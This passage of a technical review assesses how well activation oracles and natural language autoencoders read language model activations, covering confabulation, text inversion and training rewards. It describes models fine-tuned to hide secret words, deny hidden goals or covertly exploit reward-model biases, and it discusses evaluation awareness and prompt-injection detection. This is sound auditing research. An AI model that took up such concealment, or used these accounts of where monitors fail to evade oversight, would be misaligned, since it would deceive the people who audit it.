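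The interpretability baselines were pipelines of up to four steps that used tools such as the logit lens, while the oracle needed only one question. The best method without access to activations still beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. (The third, not in the table, was to name the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user. The oracle was right 97% of the time.)

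The oracle identified hidden words with 21% accuracy. An oracle without activations could average at most 5% over 20 models with 20 different words, so this one got some information about the words from the activations, though it was still wrong about four times out of five. On this task, a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than the whole sequence, but the whole sequence worked better on the other secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find out which activations work best.

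The 14% score on invented people probably reflects a small amount of real transfer. Many of the facts apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so an oracle that always named a typical food or sport would usually score around 5%. The target models may explain part of the shortfall, since they answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no versions. If the models had learned the facts only weakly, their activations may not have held them in a form that any oracle could use.

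Fine-tuned models look easier to read when the oracle only has to choose between two answers, which also prevents it from inventing a name or a story. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used an oracle trained only on the original model to study fine-tuned models that deny having a hidden goal. The oracle's preference for "No" over "Yes" separated these lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that this preference ranks a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest answer in the right order, so 0.5 is chance.

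Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. They also caution that the target models differed from the originals in only a few ways, whereas ordinary post-training changes a model in many more.

### Answers that the text already contains

A correct answer about an activation is less useful if anyone could have got it from the input text. Li and colleagues examined a test that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The verbalizer receives activations from a short phrase about, for example, a country, and has to name the country's currency. They also gave an ordinary copy of the model the phrase and the question as text, without the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, this copy and the trained verbalizer both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the copy averaged 68% and the verbalizer 61%. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence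 that a verbalizer can read more than the input.

Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion alone could produce such scores. They trained one model to reconstruct the phrase from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions using only the reconstruction. This two-step method also scored 64%, averaged over the six categories of question. The experiment shows that trained verbalizers could achieve their scores using only the words of the phrase, though it doesn't prove that they work this way internally.

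To rule out this route, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on people whose countries, foods and games were made up. The model learned the facts, but neither the trained verbalizer nor an untrained one named any of them correctly. The activations may not have held the facts in a usable form, or the verbalizer may have been unable to produce words it had never seen used that way. When the researchers also taught the facts to the verbalizer, its accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the type of fact.

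That improvement looks less impressive after the reverse test, in which only the verbalizer knew the facts. The target model had never come across these people, so a verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, but it scored between 12% and 45%. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, since each type of fact had at most ten possible values. But even the lucky guesses used made-up words that the target model had never learned, and these can only have come from the verbalizer.

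These verbalizers were trained only on LatentQA, which supplies just the system-prompt questions in Karvonen and colleagues' training recipe. On shuffled facts about invented people, their accuracy was at most 8% for any type of fact. Karvonen and colleagues report 14%, but on a rebuilt version of the data, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that broader training helps recover a little of the information found only in the target model.

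Jakkli and colleagues found text inversion in a more realistic setting. They collected about 2,300 points at which Qwen3-32B changed course while reasoning about arithmetic, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that another language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They also edited the reasoning to give the model a different reason for changing course, but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it read. Across 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from that position. Such an answer can be well grounded, since the keyword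 reached the oracle through the activation, but an overseer learns nothing from it that isn't already in the transcript.

Many of the oracle's other answers were too general to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues asked it 77 questions about activations from 33 problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic, and a Claude model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, reports that the oracles confidently invent details when pressed for specifics. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". Arranging those letters is a standard textbook exercise on the same topic, so the activation may have conveyed the topic while the language prior supplied the example.

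The target model in these experiments was unmodified, but the text and the questions were unlike the training data. The oracle did better on tasks closer to that data. When it recovered the previous tokens in a chain of reasoning, it scored 45% on a measure of overlap with the real tokens, compared with 19.5% for a language model that was given only the decoded tokens.

### When the oracle trains on the fine-tuned model

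Training an oracle on activations from the fine-tuned model makes that model less unfamiliar, but it can also make the oracle less accurate. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Qwen3-8B oracles did worst on the word that their own training model was hiding. The drop remained even when close associates of the hidden word counted as correct. Under that marking, the oracle trained on the original model scored 99%, oracles trained on models hiding a different word scored 86%, and oracles trained on models hiding the same word scored 51%.

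The blind spot depends on the oracle's training rather than on the model it reads. The researchers fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Removing the oracle's trained weight changes from layers 18 to 23 recovered the missing word more than removing them from other layers did. When the affected oracles failed, they often confidently chose a wrong word, so a reader would see a definite answer and no sign of the blind spot.

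These scores come from models that had trained only on the word game. On them, an oracle trained only on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 21% in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The studies used different target models and different numbers of words, but the fine-tuning data probably matters most. The models that Karvonen and colleagues tested had trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat, to prevent narrow fine-tuning from leaving an easily readable trace. A heavier change to a target model can also leave a stronger signal, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how well an oracle will read the model. On models trained to refuse all questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the oracles' scores were closer together.

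### Better training for the same kind of oracle

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the vagueness and the invented details without changing the basic method. Besides using the new question set and the stronger injection, they supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and took the text for token prediction from the target model's own reasoning instead of the web. On AObench, a set of 11 tests they built to resist text inversion, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. On their own, the extra layers added about 0.05 and the change of text about 0.03.

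The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so most of the vagueness remained. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, although the new questions at first led to more inventions, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. The 84.6% is an average of four tests, one of which asks for a number that the model is working with, so it isn't the share of an oracle's claims that are true.

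Supplying more activations also reduced the number of invented details, roughly in proportion to the number of token positions the oracle could read. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. Much of the confabulation may therefore come from asking about things that one activation doesn't contain.

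Bauer and colleagues also dispute some of the negative results. For example, they attribute the near-chance scores on sycophancy to the oracle's bias toward answering "No". This bias can't be the full explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC, which it doesn't lower, and got 0.60, compared with 0.83 in the later study. Their test had only 20 prompts, so the gap may partly be noise.

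The text-inversion question remains open even for the improved oracles. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the text before each activation instead of the activations themselves, and it performed about as well as an oracle. They are not confident enough in this result to call it strong evidence. If the result is right, an oracle would add little for someone who already has the transcript, though it could still show whether a particular activation contains a given fact.

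Using reinforcement learning to reward good answers directly worked less well. It improved some scores and lowered others, mainly because the language model that judged the answers couldn't reliably tell good ones from bad, since there is no known correct description of an activation's contents to compare them with.

### Reconstructing the text before answering

Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by decoding activations into the source text, which is known, so the output can be checked against it. Their method, AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), makes text inversion an explicit step. A model called the inverter reconstructs the text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone.

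The inverter first trains with cross-entropy to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. This treats every token as equally important, so Zhao and colleagues add training on preferences. The inverter writes eight reconstructions $\hat x$ of each text $x$, and each receives a reward:

$$R(x,\hat x) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ measure whether the question-answering model can answer one question about the gist and one about a detail from the reconstruction. A judge marks these answers against the source text. $A$ compares the proper nouns and numbers in the two texts:

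$$A = \frac{2\,|S\cap \hat S|}{|S|+|\hat S|}$$

where $S$ is the set from the source and $\hat S$ the set from the reconstruction. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", then $A = 2/(3+2) = 0.4$. The false "London" lowers the score, as do the missing "Paris" and "2024". This part of the reward matters because rewarding the gist alone reduced the average overlap in names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201.

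From the eight candidates, the researchers pair the best reconstruction $z^+$ that isn't badly repetitive with the worst one $z^-$, and keep the pair if their rewards differ by more than 0.2. The inverter $\pi$ then trains to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+\mid v)}{\pi_0(z^+\mid v)}-\log\frac{\pi(z^-\mid v)}{\pi_0(z^-\mid v)}\right]\right)$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the inverter from before this round of training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the inverter shifts probability from the worse text to the better one. The contrast is essential, since training only on the better reconstructions helped very little.

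Zhao and colleagues compared AVPO with other verbalizers on 1,560 texts of the same kinds as the training data, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The judge gave each answer 0 to 4 points, which the researchers divided by 4. The activation oracle answered 99.9% of the questions and scored 0.42 out of 1. Untrained patching answered 98.9% but scored only 0.03. A verbalizer's answer rate is evidently almost useless as a measure of how much it has read from the activations.

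The best AVPO inverter, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 0.62 and led to an answer 88.9% of the time. Refusals counted as zero, so its average over answered questions was about 0.70. Before preference training, it scored 0.39, below the oracle. The advantage therefore comes from the rewards, not from the two-stage design alone.

The comparison between AVPO and the oracle is not entirely even. Zhao and colleagues retrained the oracle on their own data and gave it one activation per text, although oracles make up less when given more activations. AVPO's final answers came from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model than the Llama oracle. The same Qwen model supplied the rewards and marked the test, so AVPO could have learned to produce text that this model scores highly. AVPO's reconstructions also became harder to read after preference training. The share in which at least half of the four-token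 sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%.

### Harmful requests and clinical summaries

Zhao and colleagues also tried the verbalizers on two kinds of text absent from the training data. One set contained 250 harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or hacking. The other contained 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes about fictional patients, each giving a name, age, sex and main complaint. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded the open-ended answers. The comparison included LatentQA and UAV, a verbalizer that learns to reconstruct text before it learns to answer questions.

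| Method | Right patient name | Invented patient name | Score for main complaint | Score for intent of harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Question-answering model with no text | 0% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

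None of the methods could recover names, so a single activation from the end of the sentence probably holds little usable information about them. The verbalizers trained on questions gave a name anyway. One of these, the activation oracle, scored about half marks on the main complaint, so its answers about one patient could mix real information with invented details in the same confident tone. With AVPO, the reconstruction usually contained no name, and the question-answering model could answer that none was mentioned.

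The 99% overstates how often the oracle made up a person. The researchers counted initials and placeholders as invented names, and in two of their three published examples the oracle's answer was "NAME_1". This seems to come from training chats in which such placeholders had replaced real names. It is still not the patient's name, but few readers would mistake it for a real name.

AVPO's low rate applies only to names. One summary described a 17-year-old with chest pain who had not had a flu vaccine. Before preference training, AVPO reconstructed a 17-year-old with a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. The oracle gave the patient's age as 35 and added a fever of 38.5°C, a blood-thinning drug and a recent fall. AVPO also recovered some facts less often after preference training. It gave the right sex for 96% of patients before this training and 70% afterwards, no better than the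 question-answering model did with no text.

The study doesn't establish whether the unfamiliar text caused the invented names. It has no matching figure for names in familiar kinds of text, where the oracle also answered nearly every question and was often wrong. The clinical test does show that the oracle was no less likely to answer when the text was unfamiliar and it could not recover the answer.

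### Changing only the question

Researchers can more easily isolate the effect of an unfamiliar question, because they can ask several questions about the same activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) did this with a model that recommended either walking or driving. The activations covered the tokens where the model had already stated its choice, so the task should have been easy for a working oracle. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?", and in 11 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

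The paper suggests that predicting the answer to an open question lies outside the oracle's training distribution, while choosing between two options is close to it. The last result is weaker than it looks, since an oracle that picked one of the two words at random would get 11 or more right about one time in ten. But guessing doesn't explain the improvement from 2 to 7, because both of those questions were open. The missing answers at the start can't have been due to missing information, because the activations never changed.

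Even familiar forms of question need care. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It asks with the options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the last option. However, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles handled seven new types of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is in a given language, across several wordings of each.

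No experiment on unfamiliar models or texts isolates the shift as cleanly as the change of wording does. An oracle can read a fine-tuned model that it never trained on, but its success depends on how strong a trace the fine-tuning left, and training on that model can make the oracle worse. On unfamiliar text, oracles recover the general subject much more reliably than names and other details, as they do on familiar text. With unfamiliar models and texts alike, a wrong answer could mean that the activation lacked the information or that the oracle failed to read it. Only the change of wording shows an oracle failing to report something that it later reported from the same activations. A negative answer is therefore weak evidence unless the same question, in the same words, has worked on a case where the answer is known.

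## Natural language autoencoders and their unsupported claims

An investigator can test a question for an activation oracle on cases where they already know the answer. An NLA takes no question, so the reader has to decide which claims in its description to believe. Researchers have counted how many of these claims the source text supports, mostly on ordinary text and on the models whose activations the NLAs learned to read. Even under these conditions, the source text does not support most of the specific claims.

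### Training by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbalizer. The other becomes the reconstructor after they cut it off at the layer whose activations they want to read, which is two-thirds of the way through the model for their main Claude NLAs. The reconstructor takes a description as input, and a learned linear map turns the vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

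Both copies first train on Claude's summaries, and the reconstructor learns the reverse task of producing the activation from the summary. Besides summarising the passage, Claude has to guess what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases into the descriptions. After this stage, FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

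The main stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes a group of candidate descriptions $z$ for each activation $h$, and each candidate earns a reward equal to the negative squared error of the reconstruction $\hat h(z)$:

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

Training makes the candidates that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes an ordinary training step on the new descriptions, so it keeps adapting to whatever the verbalizer writes. A penalty holds the verbalizer close to $\pi_0$, its state after the summaries. With $\pi$ for the current verbalizer and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises

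$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(h,z)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The output stays readable mainly because of the penalty and the initial summaries. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount. The finished NLAs reach an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

An FVE of 0.7 still leaves a noticeable gap between an activation and its reconstruction, and the reconstruction can lack many details. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose the mean activation has length 0.5. Guessing the mean every time would then give an average squared error of $1-0.5^2=0.75$, and an FVE of 0.7 would cut this to 0.225. The average cosine would be about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

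### Why false claims survive training

The reward compares two vectors, so it does not check the descriptions against the source text. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the names "Joseon" and "Goryeo", an earlier Korean dynasty, in all its descriptions. If the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction and reward would stay the same, but the descriptions would name the wrong dynasty. The penalty discourages such a swap because it would take the verbalizer far from its starting point. However, it does this only by favouring text that the verbalizer would have written after training on the summaries, whether or not that text is true.

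The reward also applies to the whole description. If a description with four accurate snippets and one invented quotation scores higher than the other candidates, training makes the quotation more likely along with the rest. This effect should average out over many activations, provided that inventions lower the reward.

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested what reinforcement learning removes. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on altered summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to everything it wrote, but reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100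 steps and 0.6% after 200. Zhang and Turner point out that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so a sentence repeated for every activation takes up space that could help the reconstructor.

Reinforcement learning therefore removes text that carries no information about the activation, but it can leave in false claims that vary with the activation, because the reconstructor can learn to use them. The NLA that began with deliberately false summaries had an FVE of 0.33 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.61 for the normal one, but it had almost caught up by the end. Over the same period, the share of its claims that were plausible, meaning true of the text, rose from 0.08% to only 0.7%.

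Zhang and Turner suggest two ways in which almost entirely false descriptions could reconstruct activations so well. The false claims may relate to the text in some regular way, such as by sharing its theme. Or the reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true statements, since Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly even when told to make everything false. They have some evidence for the second explanation. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the normal NLA's 0.70. At least for this small model, a high FVE mostly indicates that the description captures how the passage ends, and is much weaker evidence that claims about the rest of the passage are true.

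### How many claims the text supports

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one. A claim might concern a theme (the passage is about Joseon records), an entity (it mentions a historical figure named Jungjong) or a detail (an alleged quotation). According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of theme claims, 28% of entity claims and 24% of detail claims.

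Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. For example, when the prompt was the first line of a rhyming couplet, the NLA quoted earlier lines such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". These lines suited a playful poem but were not in the prompt. As in the example of the unnamed king, a vector can determine the theme without determining the names and quotations.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model as a judge to check each description against its source text. The judge split the description into claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. They call the share of contradicted and unsupported claims the assertion risk. A separate judge, which saw only the description, answered questions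 about the source text, such as its topic or tense, and chose the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Assertion risk | Share of description taken up by these claims | Questions answered correctly | Continuation chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
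| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

Descriptions that consist mostly of unsupported claims can therefore still be useful. One source text explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and ends with the man's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The output of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B indicated that the passage was giving someone's real name, but the names it included were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". This description would be good enough for a judge who needed only the topic. The three invented names and the real one all contain "ell", so the activation may have supplied part of the spelling and the language prior the rest.

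Lek and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions convey more than a theme. They paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to who lent the book. Without a description, the judge could only guess between the two answers. They retrained NLAs for three open models, and after the initial summaries, the right description raised the geometric mean probability of the correct answer (calculated from the average log-probabilities) from 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the model. Later in training, the range was 0.68 to 0.82. The descriptions became more informative about the particular text, but a reader would still often get such questions wrong.

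### Whether more training makes the problem worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat, and they take this as a sign that the reward doesn't directly encourage confabulation. However, Lek and colleagues found that the rate rose in all three NLAs they retrained, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They report that the rate's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

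These correlations are easy to misread, because they are for an index that also counts writing defects such as repetition, unfinished sentences and statements that conflict with one another. With $R(t)$ for the assertion risk after $t$ steps and $D(t)$ for the number of writing defects per description, the index is

$$I(t)=\frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

Assertion risk was already high at the start and rose by at most 11 percentage points. Writing defects roughly doubled, rising by between 0.71 and 1.00 per description to around 1.5. If the risk goes from 70% to 81% and the defects from 0.7 to 1.5, the index rises from 1 to 1.65, and the risk accounts for only 0.08 of the increase. The correlations therefore largely reflect worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found. In informal experiments, they improved the writing at the same FVE by removing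 a logarithm they normally apply to the reward, so part of the decline may come from this easily changed choice.

The remaining disagreement is about a rise of several points in the share of unsupported claims, and the studies differ in enough ways to explain it:

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters |
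| Writer of the first summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Text for checking claims | Similar to the training text | Texts from 12 classification data sets |
| Judge | A Claude model | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on web documents of at least 128 tokens. If many of the classification texts are as short as the one about Jonn Hart, some of the assertion risk may come from unfamiliar source text. But the texts were the same throughout training, so they can't easily explain why the risk rose.

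Zhang and Turner's results also point to a rise in unsupported claims, at least for small models. On web text that their normally trained Qwen2.5-7B NLA had not seen, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after training on the summaries to 7.6% at the end of reinforcement learning. They told their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, to be lenient with partial credit. Like Lek and colleagues, they used a target model far smaller than a current Claude model, so the flat rate for the Claude NLAs and the rise for the open ones may both be correct. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more reliable in any of these studies. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the small Qwen NLA (0.61 versus 0.70), yet a much larger share of its claims was true.

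### Information that the reward cannot detect

Lek and colleagues identify a limitation of the reconstruction reward that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that could have led to the description $z$. For any guess $u$ of length 1, the expected squared error is $2-2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$. The best guess points in the direction of $\mu(z)$, and its error is

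$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

A description affects the reward only through the average of the activations that fit it. Suppose that activations have two dimensions and point right, left, up or down, each with equal probability. With no description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left cancel, so the average is still zero and the error is still 2. The description "right or up" gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and reduces the error to 0.59. Both descriptions eliminate half of the possibilities, but only "right or up" improves the reward.

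In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), pointing right, and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each dimension. Without a description, right has a probability of 0.51 and up has 0.44, so the best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, which raises the probability of right to 0.96 and reduces the squared error to below 0.01. The description is now rewarded because it resolves an ambiguity in the noisy copy.

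The usefulness of a description varies with the amount of noise. With almost none, the copy already gives the activation away and no description can help. With nothing but noise, the task reduces to ordinary reconstruction. The Flow-NLA reward therefore adds up errors over a wide range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

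Here $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, $\epsilon$ is the noise in it, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of that noise. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$ more than an uninformative description because it eliminates half of the possibilities.

The four directions show that ordinary reconstruction can fail to reward a useful distinction. They don't show why it would encourage false claims, and Lek and colleagues treat the effect on confabulation as a question for experiment. They trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models:

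| Target model | Assertion risk with ordinary reconstruction | Assertion risk with Flow-NLA | Writing defects with ordinary reconstruction | Writing defects with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful. For Gemma-3-12B, a judge reading only the description answered 83.8% of the questions about the source correctly, compared with 84.2% for ordinary reconstruction. In another test, the judge had to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Scores fell slightly, by 2 points for Qwen and 4 for Apertus, but rose by 2.4 for Gemma.

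The new reward helps mostly by preventing assertion risk from rising during training, since the risk stays near or below its level after the first summaries. Most claims are still unsupported because the new reward also never compares a claim with the text. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

### Claims about the model's own state

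All of these rates are for claims about the source text. Lek and colleagues told their judge to leave out claims about the model's hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted only claims they could check against the passage. Auditors usually want to know what the model suspects or intends, but claims about this have no comparable error rate. The evidence on their accuracy comes from cases where researchers could confirm a claim by other means.

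In one such case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. The NLA's descriptions of one conversation mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned others. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

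In another case, a rigged calculator tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features contribute to its output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to hide it, though someone who read only that description could have drawn a more alarming conclusion.

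Anthropic has also used NLAs to estimate how often a model suspects that it is being tested. Researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and flag the response if any description refers to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If the 50 descriptions were independent, even a 0.1% chance of inventing a test in each would flag about 5% of conversations, so the NLA evidently doesn't invent tests very often in this setting.

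It is harder to tell whether the descriptions express the model's suspicion or the verbalizer's. Benchmark problems have a recognisable format, and the verbalizer is itself a copy of Claude, so it could recognise the format from the activation and infer for itself that the problem is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could in principle draw inferences that the activation doesn't contain, though they think a single activation gives it little information to infer from. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the flags became less frequent or stayed the same. Any decrease could come from a change in the model's suspicion or in the text that the verbalizer recovered. They use the measure only to compare conditions, and don't claim that a rate of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

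### Text and models that the NLA did not train on

Prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model is processing, provide some evidence about how NLAs handle unfamiliar text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the four released NLAs to every token of prompts containing injections. Descriptions at tokens inside the injected text were 13 to 66 times more likely to be about an injection than descriptions at tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions evidently reflect the content at that point, even though the NLAs were not trained on these attacks or trained to detect them.

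The same test gave misleading results on Tensor Trust, a data set in which people try to trick a model into revealing an access code. The test counted 68% to 86% of descriptions as being about the threat, and the rate was lower inside the attack than outside it. The model's normal instructions already tell it to protect the code, so an accurate description of the model following them can look like a warning.

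The best-known result on an altered model comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers first trained this version on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training), including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known errors in reward models.

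None of the invented documents were in the NLA's training text, but its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study, in response to general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?" Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA but without access to the target model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other tools but no NLA succeeded in less than 3%.

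The NLA had an important advantage because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized it from the altered model, so its weights contained the planted belief before it read any activations. When a description mentions the Oxford study, the activation may have represented the study, or it may have represented only something like chocolate in a recipe, with the verbalizer adding the study from its own weights. They describe the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that the model already had, which is compatible with either explanation.

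The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, since either way the knowledge came from the model under investigation, but it matters a great deal for whether the claim is grounded in the activation. A difference between layers suggests that the activations contributed. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer's memory were enough, the NLAs trained on the later layer should have mentioned reward models too. The comparison is not conclusive, because the NLAs were also trained separately.

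Torrielli and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using verbalizers that had never learned the secret. They used 12 fine-tuned copies of the four open models with released NLAs. Each copy hints at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" but never states it. When they applied the original verbalizers, unchanged, to these copies, the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of token positions.

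The strongest evidence comes from the prompts, which were identical for all copies of a given model and asked for the secret without containing any of the three words. At positions in these prompts, a copy's own word appeared in 12% to 25% of descriptions, and another copy's word appeared in at most 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same for each copy, so only the activations can account for the difference. Neither text inversion nor the language prior would produce a different word for each copy.

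This is clear evidence that an NLA's description can be grounded even when fine-tuning has changed the target model. It is less clear how useful the descriptions would be to an auditor who didn't know the word. At least 73% of them never mentioned it, and the auditor would have to pick it out from all the other words. Reading descriptions from more positions helps. If positions were independent, all ten descriptions in a set of ten would miss the word about 22% of the time at the lowest mention rate and 4% at the highest. As with activation oracles, the result probably also depends on how strong a trace the fine-tuning leaves.

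Anthropic relies on this kind of transfer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start the NLAs for Claude from a version of the model that has not finished training. They report that NLAs transfer well between versions, but they did not study this carefully. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, and Anthropic tries to confirm important findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

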